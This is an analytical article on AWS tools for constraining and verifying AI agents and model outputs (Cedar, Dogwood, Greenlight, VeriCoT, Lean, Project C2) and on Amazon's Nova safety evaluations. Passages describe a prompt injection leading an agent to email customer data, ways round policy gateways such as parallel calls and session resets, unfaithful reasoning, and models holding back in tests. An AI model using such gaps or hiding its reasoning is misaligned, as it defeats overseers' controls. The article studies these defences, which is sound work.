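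The gateway denies everything by default, and each rule allows a specific exception. If a company forgets to write a rule for a tool, the agent can't use that tool and some task will fail. With a list of prohibitions, the same oversight would leave the tool open to misuse. The gateway also hides from the agent any tool that the rules would always refuse. AWS argues that a model can't call a tool it hasn't been shown. A model could still try a common name such as `delete_user`, but the gateway would refuse that call too.

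### Cedar and single requests

AgentCore Policy uses Cedar, a permission language that AWS released as open source in 2023. A Cedar rule for the refund limit could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool, and the resource here is the gateway. As in AWS's older access policies, a request is allowed only if at least one "permit" rule and no "forbid" rule matches it, whatever order the rules are in. Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so evaluation always finishes and the same request always gets the same decision.

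This simplicity also makes Cedar easy for a solver to analyse. The Cedar Analysis tool converts rules into formulas and looks for probable mistakes. In one of AWS's examples, a rule requires a customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member, so it can never permit anything. In another, one rule permits Gold customers' refunds below \$100, and another forbids refunds below \$500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but together they block every refund to a Gold customer.

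Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a set of rules. Suppose a rule gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. An engineer adds a condition to the exception, limiting it to orders of more than 200 items. The new version gives a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old version refused. The solver reports that the new version is more permissive. A reviewer could easily miss this because the longer rule looks stricter, and a test would catch it only if someone tried a limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items.

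AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023) describes a formal model of the program that makes Cedar's access decisions. AWS engineers proved properties of this model, but they relied on testing to check that the Rust program customers run behaves the same way, so the proof does not cover the Rust program itself.

### Dogwood and sequences of requests

Because Cedar evaluates each request separately, the limit above permits two refunds of \$450 to the same customer. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also refer to what the agent has already done. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes four main operators:

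| Operator | What it computes | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly` | Whether an event happened within a time window | A manager approved this refund in the past hour |
| `count_within` | How many times it happened | At most five refunds an hour |
| `count_distinct_within` | How many different values occurred | Refunds to at most three customers |
| `sum_within` | A running total | At most \$500 a day |

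All four come from temporal logic, which deals with the order and timing of events. AgentCore records each request and its outcome. When a new request arrives, the software evaluates the temporal condition against this history and adds the result to the request as an extra field before Cedar makes its usual decision.

As an illustration, suppose a shop gives its refund agent two rules:

- **Spending limit:** the agent may issue a refund if the customer's refunds over the past 24 hours, including this one, total at most \$500.
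- **Prior approval:** the agent may issue a refund of any size if a manager approved that amount for that order within the past hour.

If $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ are the amounts the agent has requested for this customer in the past 24 hours, including the current request, the spending limit permits the refund when

$$r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n \leq 500.$$

The approval rule, modelled on an example in AWS's documentation, would look like this in Dogwood:

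```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"ApproveRefund"::response {
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order: context.input.order,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

A third rule lets the agent ask a manager for approval. One morning might then go as follows:

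| Time | The agent's call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Refund customer C17 \$450 for order 8841 | Allowed | The total is \$450 |
| 10:05 | Refund customer C17 \$450 for order 8842 | Refused | The total would be \$900, and no manager has approved |
| 10:20 | Ask a manager to approve \$450 for order 8842 | Allowed | The agent may always ask; the manager agrees |
| 10:25 | Refund customer C17 \$450 for order 8842 | Allowed | The approval is five minutes old |

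These rules stop the unapproved second refund, but the agent could still refund order 8842 repeatedly until 11:20. The approval rule checks only whether a matching approval exists, and nothing cancels the approval after use. A further rule that allows only one refund per order would fix this. The example in AWS's *Temporal policies*, which permits a sale of shares after a matching approval, has the same gap as printed.

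Parallel calls can also get past a limit based on a running total. In an AWS example, an agent with a \$5,000 cap requests three \$2,000 transfers at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero at each check and all three go through. If it adds up requests, the third brings the total to \$6,000 and the gateway refuses it. The two rules differ by one word, "response" or "request". Counting requests is safer but can be too strict, since a transfer that fails for technical reasons would presumably still count toward the cap.

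AgentCore's history also covers only one session, and whoever calls the gateway supplies the session ID. A customer who received \$450 in one session could receive another \$450 in the next, because the total restarts at zero. The total also resets when the company changes a temporal rule, because AgentCore then ends the open sessions. No temporal condition can look back more than 24 hours, so a monthly budget would need a different mechanism. AWS discloses that totals cover a single session, but a manager who reads "at most \$500 a day" in a list of rules may not realise that the limit applies to each session separately.

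InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's analysis tools can't handle temporal conditions. In August 2026, a company could therefore enforce a rule such as "approval before refund", but it couldn't use those tools to prove what a set of such rules would allow.

### Greenlight and dangerous combinations

Greenlight, which followed in December, appears to fill this gap. According to Frank Dickson, the analyst who spoke to CBINEWS, Greenlight's solver checks every order in which an agent might call its tools for one that breaks a rule, before the rules take effect.

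The shop's agent shows why the order matters. To check a purchase, the agent may read customers' records. To confirm a refund, it may send email. Both permissions are harmless alone, but together they allow this sequence:

1. `ReadCustomerRecord(customer: "C17")`
2. `SendEmail(to: "someone@example.com", body: ...)`

The agent could put C17's address and order history in the email. A hidden instruction in a customer's message might cause this, and a gateway that checks each call separately would permit both calls. To find the leak in advance, the solver needs a formal version of "no customer data leaves the company". It can then search for a sequence of calls $c_1, \ldots, c_n$, such as the two above, that violates this property even though the rules permit each call. If the solver shows that no such sequence exists, it has proved the property for the rules and tools as modeled.

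The shop could fix the leak by forbidding the agent from emailing anyone except the customer after it has read that customer's record. But if refunds include a free-text note that the shop's bank can read, the agent could put the data there. The solver will find this second leak only if the model represents the note as a way for data to leave the company.

A language model drafts Greenlight's rules from materials the company selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Pogorelec reports that automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and any paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before the team accepts a change, it can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Logs can reveal unwritten practices, but an old mistake in them can look like accepted practice. If the agent has been refunding delivery charges by mistake for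 months, the draft may permit this, and a comparison with the logs would show no problem.

Once people approve the rules, Greenlight deploys them to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox in which an agent runs with restricted access to everything outside. Greenlight denies access to both tools and network destinations by default. Denying network destinations matters most for coding agents, which can write their own programs and might otherwise contact a server without using any listed tool.

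Dickson notes that AgentCore Policy already checked calls outside the agent, and that Microsoft released an open-source toolkit for doing so in April. He counts rules that depend on earlier events among Greenlight's additions, but AgentCore already supported those through Dogwood. Greenlight's real advance is probably its search through sequences before deployment.

### What the guarantee covers

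Greenlight provides two guarantees. The first is that a call passing through the gateway reaches the tool only if the approved rules permit it, given the recorded history. This doesn't require a solver, since a few lines of ordinary code could refuse refunds over \$500 just as strictly. The second guarantee comes from the solver, which proves that no sequence of permitted calls violates a stated property in the formal model.

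Preethi C N, who directs AgentCore at AWS, told CRN that Greenlight offers "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent" (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). That is a fair description of the gateway if it works as designed, but the gateway could still fully enforce a bad rule. Matt Garman went further in his keynote, saying that the logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation", as quoted by Mzekandaba. The logic does not prove this, because a language model interprets the company's documents before the solver starts.

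Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, explained the proof to Fortune by comparing it to chess (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A ‘Doctor Strange’ moment for AI?*). Each piece has permitted moves, and a solver can determine whether any sequence of them leaves the king open to capture. An airline's agent likewise has permitted actions, such as cancelling or changing a ticket. If the solver finds no sequence of these that leaves a passenger stranded, Bice said, that result is the proof.

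The comparison works well for some versions of the rule. The airline could forbid its agent to cancel a ticket before booking a replacement, and a gateway can enforce that by refusing the cancellation. But if a storm grounds the flight and the agent does nothing, the passenger is stranded even though the agent made no forbidden call. Because a gateway can only refuse actions, it can enforce what formal methods call safety properties, but not liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. AWS plans to add liveness rules to Dogwood, but enforcing them would still take more than refusing actions.

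Even for forbidden actions, both guarantees depend on assumptions. Dickson praises AWS for documenting these in detail, including how numbers are rounded and which checks may be inconclusive.

The agent must have no way around the checkpoint. According to Dickson, Greenlight's permission check covers the gateway and runtime (the environment in which the agent runs) that the customer names, but doesn't confirm that the agent has no access to another gateway. If the shop's agent also has a password for the payment company's website, the spending limit doesn't apply to refunds the agent makes there.

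Tools must also return accurate results, because Greenlight's analysis assumes those results are true. In Dickson's example, an identity check mistakenly returns "verified", and the proof doesn't cover that mistake. The shop's approval rule has the same weakness. If the approval tool returns `approved: true` whenever a manager fails to answer within ten minutes, the gateway will record approvals that no manager gave.

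The values in a call must mean what the rule's author expected. Some come from a trusted source, such as a customer's membership tier in a signed login token, which the model can't alter. But the agent itself fills in most of a tool's inputs. This does little harm for an amount, because the amount is an instruction and the tool pays what the call specifies. But a date is a claim about the past. One of AWS's Cedar rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after `context.input.orderDate`, and AWS writes that the gateway will deny any such refund. The agent fills in this date too, and if it wrongly enters a recent one, the gateway will approve a refund on a two-year-old order unless the tool looks up the real date.

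Spelling can cause a similar failure. Dickson warns that a rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another. The bulk-discount rule excludes products of the type `limited_edition`. If the agent writes `limited-edition`, the exclusion doesn't apply and the discount goes through, unless another check restricts the field to a fixed list. Denying by default doesn't help, because a broad permission already covers the order. Listing the product types that qualify for a discount would be safer, since a misspelling would then lead to a refusal.

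Finally, the rules themselves must be right, and Platzer objects that no solver can establish this. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst who spoke to CBINEWS, asks what Greenlight does when an agent tries something that no rule covers. Greenlight refuses by default if the agent tries a tool that nobody approved, but it lets the call through if the agent uses an approved tool in a way that nobody foresaw, such as putting customer data in a refund note. Bellamkonda adds that a refund cap is precise enough to enforce, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it.

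### Garman's arithmetic

Garman bases his case for Greenlight on an estimate that an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The chance is about 37% if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task.

Those assumptions affect the result much more than Garman's rounding does. If errors cluster in difficult tasks, far more tasks can succeed at the same average error rate. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in 95% of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other 5%. The average is still 0.1% per step, but about 95% of tasks finish without an error. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.01%, and its chance of success rises to 90% without any gateway.

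How much a gateway helps depends on how many of the errors break a rule:

| Share of errors that break a rule | Error rate left per step | Chance of no remaining error in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 37% |
| Half | 0.05% | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 0.01% | 90% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the agent finds the right action after every refusal. They also depend on a share that nobody seems to have measured. Refunding \$450 to the wrong customer breaks neither of the shop's rules, and neither does refusing a refund the shop owes. If an agent mostly makes mistakes like these, Greenlight would barely change Garman's 37%. The stronger argument for a gateway is that it can prevent the most damaging errors, such as transferring a company's whole bank balance, even if they are a tiny share of the total. But a gateway can't stop an agent that pursues a harmful aim through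 permitted calls.

### How well language models write the rules

A company can also describe its rules to AgentCore in English, and a language model translates them into Cedar. Software first checks that each rule refers to tools and fields that exist. Cedar Analysis then looks for rules that permit everything, permit nothing or contain impossible conditions, and the results guide corrections. AWS now offers a similar service for rules about sequences, described in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

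AWS writes that this loop "significantly improves the accuracy" of the generated rules but gives no figures. Some improvement is plausible, since the checks catch real mistakes. But they can't catch a rule that seems reasonable and has the wrong content, such as a refund limit of \$5,000 instead of \$500. The unsafe drafts in Acar and Goldweber's experiment suggest that this risk is real, although their rules were for configuring cloud resources, and rules for agents may be easier or harder to write.

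AWS doesn't appear to have published any such measurements for Greenlight. A buyer would want to know how often the drafted rules match what an expert would have written, how many legitimate calls they block, and how often the solver reaches no conclusion. Customers' accounts don't yet provide this information either. Presidio, a consultancy, told Millward that it had been experimenting with an early version, but Delta Air Lines and LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company, have only described what they plan to do.

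Dickson recommends that companies first run new rules in a mode that only logs the calls the rules would have blocked, and that a person stay involved in any irreversible action until the company trusts the rules. A company could use the logs to make its own estimate of how many legitimate calls the rules would block. It would learn much less about the harmful calls they would let through, because a few weeks of ordinary work may include no attacks.

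## Checking a model's reasoning and the code it writes

AWS also applies solvers and proof checkers to the reasoning and programs that models write. Suppose a benefits office asks a model whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualified for child benefits in 2023. ARc would check the final answer. Another tool could check the written steps, since a model may reach the right answer through a wrong step. If the office instead wanted a program to decide all such applications, a check would have to cover every child, because a program that is right about Charlie may be wrong about another child.

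### How VeriCoT checks a chain of thought

VeriCoT checks a model's written reasoning steps, or chain of thought. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a method for subjects such as law and medicine, where readers care about the argument as well as the answer. All but one of the team work at AWS, and Feng did the research as an intern there.

A language model translates each step into a formula $F$, adding new variables where necessary. Unlike ARc's rules, these formulas can contain "for every" and "there exists". If $E$ stands for everything the chain has established so far, an SMT solver then distinguishes three cases:

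- If $E \models \neg F$, the step contradicts what came before and fails.
- If $E \models F$, the step follows and passes.
- If neither holds, the step needs another premise.

In the third case, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common knowledge. VeriCoT discards any that contradict $E$ and joins the rest into a formula $Q$. The step passes if $E \wedge Q \models F$ and is otherwise "ungrounded". A step also fails if the model can't translate it after several attempts. A chain is valid only if every step passes.

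For Charlie, the result looks like this:

| Step | Added premise | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
| He is at most 18 in 2023 | Nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their birth year | Common knowledge |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
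| Charlie qualifies | None needed | Earlier steps |

The third step misquotes the document's age limit but still passes, because a rule that covers everyone under 21 also covers everyone up to 18. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report "Charlie is at most 15" as a contradiction. By their definitions, the statement should be ungrounded, because the added premise establishes only that he is 18 or younger, which allows him to be 14.

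The premises are the weak point because the language model looks for statements that would make the step follow, which could lead it to invent them. VeriCoT can use a second language model to judge whether each premise comes from the document or is acceptable as common knowledge. On tax questions, this second model accepted 93.5% of the premises attributed to the document and 83.9% of those attributed to common knowledge. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the translated steps follow from the inferred premises. It can't guarantee that the premises or the original English steps are correct.

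### How well a valid chain predicts a correct answer

The team tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. ProofWriter consists of puzzles with invented rules, such as "If something is big then it visits the rabbit." BioASQ has biomedical questions about research abstracts, and the SARA part of LegalBench has questions about US tax law.

| Dataset | Correct answers overall | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those | Chains that passed without added premises |
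|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 3.3% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 2.9% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 0.6% |

The last column shows how much VeriCoT depends on its added premises. Two other baselines, one that refines explanations with a theorem prover and one that translates steps directly into logic, passed at most 14.8% of chains on any dataset. On ProofWriter and SARA, however, the direct translation was slightly more reliable when it passed a chain.

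On ProofWriter, where the puzzles are already close to logic, a VeriCoT pass is a strong predictor of a correct answer, as Feng and colleagues say. Their evidence for the same claim on the other two datasets is weak. About 56 of the 367 tax chains passed, and 87% of those had correct answers, which is only about four more correct answers than one would expect from 56 chains picked at random. On BioASQ the gain is two or three correct answers out of 86, and chance could easily explain both gains.

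VeriCoT finds faults that checking only the answer would miss. In one ProofWriter puzzle, the model correctly concluded that the mouse visits the rabbit, but its reasoning included the claim that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of eating. In the puzzle, the rabbit also eats the dog. VeriCoT marked the step as ungrounded, and the model removed the claim, which the argument did not need.

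### Self-correction and training

When a chain fails, VeriCoT can return the faulty steps, formulas and premises to the model and prompt it for a new version. With the judge's comments included, this raised the pass rate to 60.6% on ProofWriter, 36.9% on BioASQ and 23.0% on SARA. The share of correct answers hardly changed, falling by about two points on ProofWriter and one on BioASQ and rising by one on SARA. The revisions mostly made the model's arguments easier for VeriCoT to verify and did little to improve its answers.

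Some of these revisions may make the reasoning less informative. In a tax example, the model wrote that there "might be jurisdictional implications" because the employer was American. VeriCoT couldn't translate a mere possibility, so the step failed. The model dropped the step, and the new chain passed. Feng and colleagues regard the step as unnecessary, and they may be right, but a lawyer might well want to know about the doubt.

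The team also used the verdicts for training. Training changes the model itself, so unlike a guardrail, it still has an effect when nobody runs the checker. The team first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 1,200 of Claude's chains that had passed. They then used about 900 pairs of passing and failing chains for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one text over another. Separate runs used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

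| Training | Correct on ProofWriter | Correct on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 77.4% |
| Randomly chosen chains | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| Chains that passed | 51.1% | 79.7% |
| Chains that passed, then preference pairs | 51.8% | 79.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | 58.5% | 76.2% |
| Reward for correct answers and passing chains | 59.5% | 77.6% |

Training on reasoning chains that passed VeriCoT's checks gave a modest gain over training on chains chosen at random. The preference pairs then raised the pass rate by about four points on each dataset but barely affected accuracy. On ProofWriter, simply rewarding correct answers worked much better than either method, even though the team labels the reinforcement-learning runs as only four steps long. VeriCoT's checks are probably most useful when no answer key is available.

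A model that learns from a checker may also learn the checker's blind spots. For example, the training would favour chains of reasoning that leave out doubts that can't be translated into formal logic, even when those doubts are reasonable. The training signal is cleaner when the model writes proofs directly in a formal language such as Lean, because the checker can judge them without a language model translating them first. Byron Cook told Werner Vogels that DeepSeek had combined reinforcement learning with Lean.

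### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A valid argument for an answer may not be the reason the model gave that answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written steps. In unfaithful reasoning, the steps look plausible, but the prompt influences the answer directly rather than through them.

Researchers often test this by adding a hint to the prompt. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written steps give other reasons, the steps are unfaithful. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). If the benefits office's prompt mentioned that a colleague thought Charlie qualified, the model might answer "yes" for that reason and still write the same four steps. VeriCoT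 would pass them because it examines only the text.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which a model's written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the task, but also work showing that models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Researchers can investigate a particular case by changing a step in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, but VeriCoT doesn't do this.

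Feng and colleagues don't answer the objection, but it doesn't matter for one of their purposes. A tax adviser who wants a sound argument can use a valid one wherever it came from. But someone who wants to know whether the model has a hidden reason for its advice learns little from finding that the argument is valid. Self-correction makes this problem worse, because a model that keeps its answer and rewrites the argument until it passes is justifying the answer after the fact.

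### Proofs about programs

A computer executes the code a model writes, so the code determines the result. A proof about a program can cover every possible input. AWS was producing such proofs well before generative AI, but experts had to write most of them.

AWS hopes to have AI do that work mainly with Lean, whose creator, Leo de Moura, is now a vice president at AWS. He explained to Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean users write programs, properties the programs should have, and proofs of those properties. To trust a proof, one needs to trust only the kernel, the part of Lean that checks it, so it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable model wrote the proof. AI Engineer (2026) mentions kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean, so a sceptic can check the same proof with several.

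The property being checked may still be about a simplified model of the software, as it is for Cedar. Cedar's Lean models are about a tenth the size of the production code, according to the Lean project's website. Proofs about the code that runs are becoming easier to produce. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These proofs don't rely on the compiler being correct, because they are about its output.

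### Project C2

AWS announced Project C2, short for Code Confidence, on 30 November 2026. It combines language models with tools such as Lean to find bugs that appear only when events happen in an unlucky order. Ordinary tests rarely find these bugs because there are so many orders to try. If two programs run side by side and each takes ten steps, the steps can interleave in

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

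different ways. Brooker (2026), in *Project C2*, gives the example of Paxos, a procedure by which several machines agree on a value. One round among three machines can have more than 90,000 orders, even before any messages get lost or repeated. A proof doesn't have to list them. It can show that some property holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it, which means that the property holds after any sequence of steps.

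C2 first reads the code and its documentation to work out what the software should do, then tries to prove that the software does it. If the proof fails, C2 either revises its idea of the intended behaviour or treats the mismatch as a bug. It then writes a test that reproduces the bug in the real software, and it can also develop a fix.

AWS reports more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects. Lagonsin (2026), in *AWS launches Project C2 to spot rare software bugs*, describes one in a database that stores data across several servers under a single leader. A server that was no longer the leader could keep processing a batch of expired leases, which are temporary claims on a resource, using outdated information, and might then act on resources that the new leader had already reassigned. A company that expected one payment processor could end up with two and charge customers twice. In another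 database, a background process could clear the warning about a failed write to disk. The database would then accept new data even though the earlier data might not be safe and could be lost in a reboot.

A developer can run the reproducing test without understanding the proof, which makes it good evidence that the behaviour occurs. The test doesn't show whether the developers intended that behaviour. AWS shared fixes with the projects' maintainers, but KBY Technologies' *AWS Project C2 Claims 800 Bugs Found in 22 Open Source Projects* (2026) points out that AWS hasn't named the projects, published a false-positive rate or said how many bugs the maintainers confirmed.

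Missed bugs would be harder to notice. C2 infers the specification, so it could misclassify a bug as intended behaviour, adjust the specification to match and then prove the faulty code correct. No test would reveal the bug, since C2 writes tests only for mismatches it classifies as bugs.

Brooker also writes that C2 finds bugs "even the most advanced AI models aren't finding", but AWS hasn't published a comparison. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published two days after C2's launch, compared four ways of using language models to find code that breaks its own implicit rules, and the simplest methods worked best. C2 may target different kinds of bugs from those in the study, and mathematics should help most when the number of possible orders is huge. Still, C2 needs to be tested against a strong model with a plain prompt to see whether its extra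 methods help.

### Checking requirements in Kiro

Kiro, AWS's tool for writing software with AI agents, asks the user about the specification instead of inferring all of it. Its requirements analysis, which AWS launched in May 2026, runs before the agent designs or writes anything. As Kiro's *Requirements analysis* explains, a language model first rewrites vague requirements as testable ones and then translates them into logic several times. A solver groups translations that mean the same thing. Kiro measures the disagreement by semantic entropy, which researchers usually define as

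$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of translations in group $c$. If all the translations agree, $H$ is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 1. Kiro accepts the majority reading when entropy is low and rejects the translation when entropy is high. In between, it asks the user to choose. For example, "remove the record" could mean erasing a record or hiding it and keeping it for auditors.

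The solver then looks for conflicts and gaps. In one of Kiro's examples, a shop must fulfil any submitted order that is in stock and must never fulfil an order that it has cancelled and refunded. These two rules conflict if a customer resubmits a cancelled order. Like ARc, Kiro generates scenarios that the rules permit, but it uses a language model to pick out the surprising ones to show the user.

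Kiro's page gives no accuracy figures for the analysis, and the percentages it quotes come from outside studies of why requirements matter. In a 2025 study, making clear prompts ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory reduced the share of programs that worked on the first attempt by 20–40%. Kiro's developers say that language models are quite good at translating individual requirements but worse at supplying unwritten background facts, such as the fact that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it. Without those facts, the solver may report problems that could never occur.

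Users can also let a language model answer Kiro's questions for them, which saves time, but then nobody has confirmed what the users intended. The solver checks only the requirements, so finding them consistent doesn't prove that the program meets them. An agent writes the program afterwards, and Kiro's workflow checks it with property-based tests, which test whether a general property holds for many generated inputs.

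### What a correct program shows about the model that wrote it

Even a full proof that a program is correct is little evidence about the model that wrote it. If a model writes a program for the benefits office and Lean's kernel accepts a proof that the program applies the age and residence rules to every child, the office can rely on that result without trusting the model. But the office can't infer from the proof that the model is trustworthy, because a deceptive model could write the same program and proof.

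A model's long record of writing verified programs would be evidence of skill, and perhaps of a tendency to do what users ask when a checker will inspect the work. It would be weaker evidence about the model's unchecked work, or about anything the specifications omit. For example, the benefits program could decide every case correctly and also send applicants' addresses to an outside server. In many programming languages, a proof that its decisions are correct wouldn't rule that out.

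## What Amazon's Nova reports and other publications say about safety

Amazon has also published evidence from tests of how its own Nova models behave. Its Nova Responsible AI team reported on Nova Premier in July 2025 and on Nova 2.0 Lite in January 2026. The team tested whether each model could help people build weapons of mass destruction, help them break into computer systems, or carry out AI research by itself. It judged both models safe to release.

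### How a safety test differs from a proof

Unlike a proof, a safety test covers only the prompts that somebody tried. Suppose testers send a model 100 dangerous requests, drawn at random from some large pool, and it refuses them all. If the model would answer a share $p$ of the pool, the chance of 100 refusals in a row is

$$(1-p)^{100},$$

which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 3%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the model would answer fewer than 3% of such requests. But at 3%, a person who tried 50 wordings would have a 78% chance of at least one answer, if the attempts were independent. Real attackers also don't choose their wordings at random. They look for ones that work.

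Tests of ability are harder to interpret than tests of refusal. A model that fails a hacking exercise may lack the skill, but it may also have had poor tools or instructions, been blocked by a filter, or held back. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform at its best. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

Developers usually decide how much ability is too much by setting a capability threshold, a description of what a model would have to be able to do before it needs extra safeguards. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body in which Amazon takes part, calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk". It also describes thresholds that start from an intolerable outcome, such as a successful attack, and work back to the ways a model could contribute to it. With both kinds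 of threshold, the conclusion is a judgement based on a sample. However, testing examines the real model and can begin without a formula for "helps a novice build a weapon".

### The Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025. It followed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul that Amazon had endorsed. The framework sets three thresholds.

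| Area | A model crosses the threshold if it could |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Give expert-level, interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon |
| Offensive cyber operations | Enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Automated AI research and development | Replace human researchers and fully automate the creation and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks |

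For the first two, the model must also provide "material uplift", meaning substantial help beyond what people can get from public research, internet search and existing tools.

These thresholds are high. A model that helped a trained chemist make a weapon but was no use to a beginner would not reach the first threshold, and a model that did 90% of the work of AI research would not reach the third. The framework's definitions also use words such as "material" and "reliably" without quantifying them, although Amazon advises ARc customers to avoid such wording in their policies.

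The framework commits Amazon to testing its models during training, before release, and before any update that could make them significantly more capable. A "maximal capability evaluation" is meant to find the most a model can do, using benchmarks, red teaming (experts try to get harmful help from the model), and uplift studies (controlled trials comparing people who have the model with people who don't).

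If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon promises not to deploy it without appropriate safeguards. Some safeguards, such as content filters and safety training, are meant to stop users from drawing out the dangerous capability. Others protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft. Amazon then tests whether the safeguards work. The evaluation team must report the crossing to the executive in charge of model development, the chief security officer and the lawyers, and senior leaders make the final decision.

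Under the framework, Amazon can still sell a model with a dangerous capability if its leaders are satisfied with the safeguards, and no outsider has a veto. The framework's promise concerns deployment, which fits weapons and hacking better than AI research, because a model that could replace researchers would have its first effects inside the company, possibly months before any customer used it. None of the three thresholds covers a model that deceives its developers or works against them.

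Amazon promises to revisit the framework at least once a year. Its January 2026 evaluation still cites the 2025 text.

### Weapons

Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, compared Premier, at that time Amazon's most capable model, with the older Nova Pro. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, repeated most of the benchmarks with the newer model and added a test in virology. The 2026 report gives these scores:

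| Benchmark | Task | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP-Chem | 408 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Correct an error planted in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | Find and correct mistakes in protocols, in free text | 11% | 23% | 24% |
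| Virology Capabilities Test | Solve problems in complex virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |

The models differ little in factual knowledge of biology. The larger gains are in practical laboratory problems, which probably matter more to someone trying to make a weapon. Expert virologists average only 22.1% on the virology test, even with internet access. The team cites this figure to show how hard the test is, but doesn't mention that both newer models scored higher than the experts. Written questions can't establish that a model could guide a beginner through real laboratory work, so the scores don't prove that Premier or Lite crossed the threshold. But neither report gives a score that would have counted as crossing it, so it is hard to see how any benchmark result could have changed the verdict.

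For Premier, Amazon also had Nemesys Insights, an outside evaluator, ask the model 120 biology questions. Three experts scored each answer. Premier refused 17% of the questions, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the remaining 78 directly. Those 78 included 44 that experts had said a model should definitely not answer. Amazon reports this as a failure rate of 61%, which implies that about 72 of the 120 questions were in that category. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness, with a risk score of 4.2, where lower is safer.

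Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed a capability that is necessary, but not sufficient, for crossing the threshold on biological weapons. Amazon released the model as "safe", which here means that it was below the threshold, not that it usually refuses dangerous questions. Premier answered most of the worst ones in this sample.

The Premier report refers to uplift studies, but this exercise did not compare people with and without the model. It also left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Krishna and colleagues describe it as a limited, exploratory analysis and promise more rigorous studies for later models.

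The study of Nova 2.0 Lite was much larger, with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys again placed the model below the overall threshold, but this time it found a meaningful uplift in one area. With the model's help, people produced better scientific and technical plans for a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring on related topics, and it deserves credit for acting on an unwelcome result and publishing it. However, the report gives no results from repeating the test with the new filters, so their effect is unknown.

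It also leaves out most of what a reader needs to assess the study, including how many people had the model, what they had to do, how large the uplift was, and how much uplift would have been too much. Sample size matters for the three areas where Nemesys found no problem. If the 800 people were split equally among four types of weapon, and half of each group used the model, each comparison would be between two groups of 100. If half of the unaided group completed a task, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70% among those using the model, and it would often miss a smaller one.

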